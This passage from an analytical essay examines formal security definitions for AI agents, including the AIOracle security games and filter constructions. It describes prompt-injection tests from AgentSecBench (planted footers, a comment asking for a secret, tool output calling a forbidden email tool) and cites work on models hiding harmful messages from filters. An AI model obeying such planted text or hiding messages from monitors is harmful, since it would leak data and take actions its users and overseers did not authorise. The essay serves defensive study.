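In 2009, Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this procedure was secure. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann found an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations. An intruder between the devices replaces both $y$-coordinates with 0. In a quarter of cases, both devices then compute the key 0, which the intruder also knows. The codes still match, because real devices compute them from the $x$-coordinates alone. Lindell's proof covered a slightly different protocol, in which the code depended on the whole points, so the displayed codes would almost certainly have differed.

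Koblitz and Menezes also criticise the definitions themselves. In *Another Look at Security Definitions* (2011), they report "a surprising amount of uncertainty" about which ones are right, and find that even elegant definitions miss many kinds of attack.

Goldreich, replying to their original article, argues that adversaries make clear definitions essential. An attacker acts after the designer has finished and looks for conditions the designer did not expect, so the designer's intuition about normal conditions is a poor guide. He blames the failure of the broken encryption schemes on their definitions, not on the proofs. He also says a proof's assumptions should be simpler than its conclusion, since otherwise one might as well assume the system is secure.

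The two sides disagree less about definitions than their tone suggests. Koblitz and Menezes themselves ask for a precise description of the protocol and a definition of the adversary. They accept that proofs force authors to be precise and rule out some kinds of attack, so testers can concentrate on the others. They mainly object to people who treat a theorem as a guarantee for a real product. On this view, a security proof for an agent still needs definitions, and the definition of the agent must also match the program that runs.

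Goldreich's rule about simple assumptions is harder to carry over from cryptography to agents. A security proof for encryption can rest on the difficulty of a problem such as factoring large numbers, which is easy to state and has resisted many attempts at a solution. A proof about a language model has no comparable assumption to rest on. Assuming that the model ignores planted notes is almost the same as assuming that it is secure against them. Agent researchers can therefore borrow cryptography's definitions and games more easily than its proofs.

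### AIOracles and the attacker's advantage

Villa and colleagues borrow both. Their general model, the AIOracle, covers classifiers, chatbots and agents, and has two phases. LEARN turns data into a model in one or more rounds. INFER takes a prompt, a context and the model, and returns a result. For the trading agent, the prompt is the user's request, the context contains the system prompt and tool results, and the result is text that may request tool calls. A predicate $\phi(\text{prompt}, \text{context}, \text{result})$ equals 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless, and 0 otherwise.

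Unlike the pair of a model and a set of tools, the predicate defines which outputs are right. But it applies to one result at a time, so it can enforce a limit on total purchases only if the context lists the earlier orders.

An AIOracle is $p$-complete if, for every efficient algorithm $\mathcal{B}$ that chooses a prompt and a context without seeing the model,

$$\Pr[\phi(\text{prompt}, \text{context}, \text{result}) = 1] \ge p.$$

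The security game then measures what an attacker can add:

1. LEARN produces the model. An attacker with the power `inject_learn` may replace the data in a round.
2. The attacker may inspect the finished model with the power `see_model`, or send it queries with `black_box`.
3. The attacker chooses the prompt and, with `inject_infer`, the context.
4. INFER produces the result. The attacker wins if $\phi = 0$, unless the win was trivial.

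A second predicate, $\psi$, identifies trivial wins. For example, an attacker who trains a model to say that elephants can fly should not win by asking about elephants and receiving that answer.

Since even an unattacked system makes mistakes, Villa and colleagues subtract the failure rate that completeness allows:

$$\mathrm{Adv} = \Pr[\text{the attacker wins}] - (1 - p).$$

If the trading agent has $p = 0.95$, it may fail in 5 per cent of runs without an attack. An attacker who makes it fail in 30 per cent of runs has an advantage of $0.30 - 0.05 = 0.25$. An AIOracle is $\varepsilon$-secure against given attacker powers if no efficient attacker with those powers has an advantage above $\varepsilon$.

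The attacker's advantage depends on which value of $p$ is used. Completeness only requires a success rate of at least $p$, so the same agent is also 0.60-complete, and with that value the advantage would be $0.30 - 0.40 = -0.10$. The value of $p$ must therefore be the largest for which the definition holds. Even then, an unreliable agent can look secure. If its largest $p$ is 0.60 and it fails 45 per cent of the time under attack, the advantage is only 0.05, although it fails more often under attack than the first agent. Reports of the advantage should therefore include $p$.

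The definition of completeness also covers more than honest use. The algorithm $\mathcal{B}$ may choose any context, including one with a planted note, and Villa and colleagues point out that completeness is the security game with `inject_infer` as the only power. An attacker who can only write prompts and notes therefore never has a positive advantage. Instead, a note that works in 30 per cent of runs lowers $p$ to 0.70 or less. The advantage of 0.25 must come from an attacker with another power, such as querying the model beforehand. One could repair this by restricting $\mathcal{B}$ to a fixed collection of ordinary requests, so that $p$ measures everyday reliability and the advantage includes the effect of planted text.

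A definition can also reveal that two goals conflict. Villa and colleagues consider a classifier that labels pictures as cats or dogs after training on $n$ examples. A common definition of confidentiality requires that nobody who sees the model can tell which of two versions of one training example went into it, except with an advantage of at most $\varepsilon$ over guessing. Now swap the labels in the training data one at a time. Each swap changes the probability of a given answer by at most $2\varepsilon$. After $n$ swaps, every cat has the label "dog", and a useful classifier would have to reverse its answers. If the method works equally well whatever names the labels have, its success rate satisfies

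$$p \le \tfrac{1}{2} + n\varepsilon.$$

With 1,000 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the classifier is right at most 60 per cent of the time. Villa and colleagues conclude that this kind of confidentiality is incompatible with usefulness. Their conclusion holds for the tiny values of $\varepsilon$ that cryptographers prefer, but raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 raises the bound to 150 per cent, which doesn't limit the classifier's accuracy.

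### When the filter rejects everything

To make proofs manageable, Villa and colleagues split $\phi$ into two requirements, for example harmlessness $\phi_1$ and helpfulness $\phi_2$, and assign each to a separate AIOracle. In this dual construction, a "creative" AIOracle proposes a result that should satisfy $\phi_2$, and a "boring" one decides whether the proposal satisfies $\phi_1$. The system returns the proposal if the boring AIOracle accepts it and an empty result otherwise.

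Their theorem states that if both parts are complete and secure, the combination is complete and secure for $\phi_1 \wedge \phi_2$, which requires both properties. If the filter is right with probability at least $p_1$ and the creative part with probability at least $p_2$, the claimed bound is

$$p \ge p_1 + p_2 - 1.$$

The proof sketch adds up the failure rates of the parts, on the grounds that the combination fails only if one of them does. For $p_1 = 0.98$ and $p_2 = 0.95$, the failure rates add up to 0.07, which gives 0.93 for the combination. A similar sum bounds the attacker's advantage.

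This reasoning leaves out correct rejections. Suppose $\phi_2$ requires the trading agent to place an order when ETH is cheap enough, and $\phi_1$ forbids orders above 1 ETH. Whenever the price is low enough, the creative part proposes an order for 50 ETH. The proposal satisfies $\phi_2$, so the creative part has done its job. The filter correctly rejects the proposal every time. Both $p_1$ and $p_2$ are 1, so the theorem implies that the combination always succeeds. But the system never buys anything, so it violates $\phi_2$ every time.

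One could save the theorem by counting an empty result as helpful, but then a program that never answers would be perfect, and the definition would be nearly as empty as the formula in Lipton's story. It is better to prove two separate statements. If empty results are harmless, a harmful result gets through only when the filter makes a mistake, however bad the proposals are. For usefulness, the creative part must produce proposals that satisfy both requirements. If it does so with probability at least $q$, then

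$$p \ge q + p_1 - 1.$$

With $q = 0.90$ and $p_1 = 0.98$, the system succeeds at least 88 per cent of the time. The repair also matters under attack, because a planted note that provokes harmful proposals can stop the agent from working even if the filter catches them all. Villa and colleagues intend $\phi$ to cover availability, so stopping the agent counts as a successful attack.

### Defining only the boundary

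A practical objection is that controlling what an agent does requires a definition only of the boundary where effects occur, not of the model. David and colleagues define this boundary in their theorem about contracts, which holds whatever the model outputs.

The objection is right for limits on spending, targets or recipients, but the boundary still needs a definition. In David and colleagues' example, a client allows tests on "all subdomains" of its website, and someone has to decide whether that includes a subdomain that points to another company's servers. Some claims also cannot be proved at the boundary. A monitor at the exchange can cap purchases, but it cannot establish who requested them or what influenced a public post. Defining the boundary does not ensure that the agent is useful either.

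### A predicate that nobody can compute

Villa and colleagues write that $\phi$ is "not implementable". No program can decide in general whether a result is correct, useful and harmless, and people disagree about it too. In their example, a user asks for her next meeting and is told that it is the one after her current meeting, which is correct but useless.

A theorem can still hold for every possible $\phi$, just as the theorem about contracts holds for every possible model. The repaired bounds for the dual construction are an example. But to use them, a developer needs values for $p_1$ and $q$, and she has to judge results to find those values. Goldreich's rule about assumptions applies here. The dual construction derives the security of a system from the security of its filter, but Villa and colleagues expect the filter to be about as complex as the part it checks, so the assumption is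 hardly simpler than the conclusion. They raise a related doubt about Conseca, a system in which one language model writes the security policy for another, because the model that writes the policy is open to the same attacks. The same doubt applies to a dual construction that uses a language model as its filter.

Sarah Ball, Shafi Goldwasser and others proved in 2025, under cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious model can hide harmful messages in its output so that no efficient filter recognises them. Villa and colleagues answer that such a model contradicts their notion of completeness. The theorem therefore still holds, but a developer would need some reason to believe that her model has no hidden channel.

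For a deployed agent, it is usually better to replace $\phi$ with a condition a program can check, such as "the total of all orders is at most 1 ETH". This covers only a small but clearly defined part of harmlessness.

### A proof about a different system

The Bluetooth case supports another objection, that a proof gives no protection once the deployed system departs from the model. Koblitz and Menezes quote Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot, who write that a proof "can deliver guarantees only about a mathematical system, not a real-world one".

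An agent system can depart from a proof's assumptions in many ways. For example, a proof that assumes transcripts only grow no longer applies once the harness summarises old messages, and the agent's behaviour may not reveal this. Garby and colleagues reduce the gap between the proof and the system by proving their theorem about the interpreter that actually runs.

The objection is a reason to check formal definitions against the deployed system rather than do without them. Lindell had written down how his version computed the six-digit code, so anyone could compare it with the Bluetooth standard and find the missing coordinate. Likewise, if a proof has the stated assumption that transcripts only grow, an engineer can search the harness's settings for a summary feature that would violate it. She could not do this with only an informal claim that the agent is secure.

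### Testing with security games

Finally, testers find flaws without formal definitions. A tester who plants a note and then sees an order for 50 ETH has shown that the agent is vulnerable, without having to define what an agent is. But she needs to know that the order counts as a failure, and results from different testers are comparable only if they count the same things as failures.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, use security games for this purpose, to measure agents and not to prove anything about them. They define three:

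- In the instruction game, the user asks for a summary of a document whose footer tells the model to print a certain marker. The attacker wins if the marker appears in the answer.
- In the confidentiality game, the model reads records of two customers but may reveal only one customer's data. The other record contains a secret code, and a planted comment asks for it. The attacker wins if the code appears.
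- In the tool game, the output of a tool tells the model to use a forbidden tool, such as one that sends email. The attacker wins if the model requests the forbidden action. Nothing is actually sent.

Each attack has a control, an identical task without the malicious text. The measured advantage is the attacker's success rate minus the rate at which the same event occurs in the controls. The control rate is the measured counterpart of the assumed rate $1 - p$ in the AIOracle game.

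Alpay and Alpay tested six conditions on two very small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, with eight tasks per game. There were 576 runs, including controls. No marker, code or forbidden action appeared in any control, so the advantage equals the success rate. The table gives successful attacks out of 16 for each game, converted from the published rates. A channel counts as closed if the defence removed the forbidden text before the model could read it.

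| Defence | Instruction game | Confidentiality game | Tool game | Channels closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 15 | 0% |
| Delimiters that mark untrusted text as data | 1 | 9 | 11 | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious lines | 0 | 2 | 0 | 54% |
| Removal of other customers' records | 0 | 0 | 16 | 33% |
| Removal of forbidden tool names | 0 | 3 | 0 | 33% |
| Combination | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The last column is the most useful idea in the benchmark. Delimiters ask the model to respect a boundary but leave the secret in front of it, so any protection depends on how the model behaves. Removing the record takes the secret out of the model's reach. Alpay and Alpay turn this into a bound. Let $q$ be the probability that the channel stays open, $\delta$ the probability that the model invents the forbidden text by itself when the channel is closed, and $r$ the probability that a final check misses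 a forbidden action. The probability that such an action takes place is then at most

$$r\,(q + (1 - q)\,\delta).$$

With $q = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.001$ and $r = 0.05$, this is about 0.5 per cent. The experiment had no final check, so it gives no estimate of $r$.

The results are modest evidence. The instruction attack never worked on the undefended models, so we learn almost nothing about the defences from that game. Delimiters let through 21 of 48 attacks, compared with 18 without any defence. That difference is too small to show that delimiters do harm. The combination deletes strings that look like the secret codes, so its perfect score in the confidentiality game mainly confirms that the deletion works. Even if the 48 attacks were independent samples of the attacks an agent will meet, a true success rate of 6 per cent would still produce no successes about one time in twenty.

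The games also detect only exact strings, so a model that spelled out the secret code with spaces between the letters would pass. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this, and write that a violation proves insecurity in that game but the absence of violations does not certify an agent. Testing therefore needs very few definitions to refute a security claim, but it cannot replace a proof.

### How much to define

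The amount of definition depends on the claim:

| Claim about the trading agent | What needs a definition | What can stay undefined |
|---|---|---|
| A planted note made it order 50 ETH | The harmful event and a way to observe it | The model, the harness and all other attacks |
| Attacks of a certain kind succeed in at most 5 per cent of runs | The harmful event, the tested configuration, and how testers choose tasks and attacks | How the model works |
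| It never orders more than 1 ETH in total | The events, their amounts, and the monitor that every order must pass | The model, the prompt and the transcript |
| A given order came from the declared agent | The model, the tools, the starting transcript, the update rule, and what counts as an actual run | Whether the order was sensible |
| The user's balance does not influence its public posts | The program that handles the data, the labels, and what an observer can see | The model, provided that its replies depend only on the conversation |
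| Its results are always helpful and harmless | The predicate $\phi$, and assumptions about the model from which $\phi$ follows | Very little |

The user whose agent paid 2,105 dollars including the fee had not specified whether her limit covered the total charge. If she specifies that it does, a monitor that knows the fee can enforce the limit without any definition of the language model. If she also wants evidence that the agent, and not its host, decided to buy, she needs the definitions in the fourth row.
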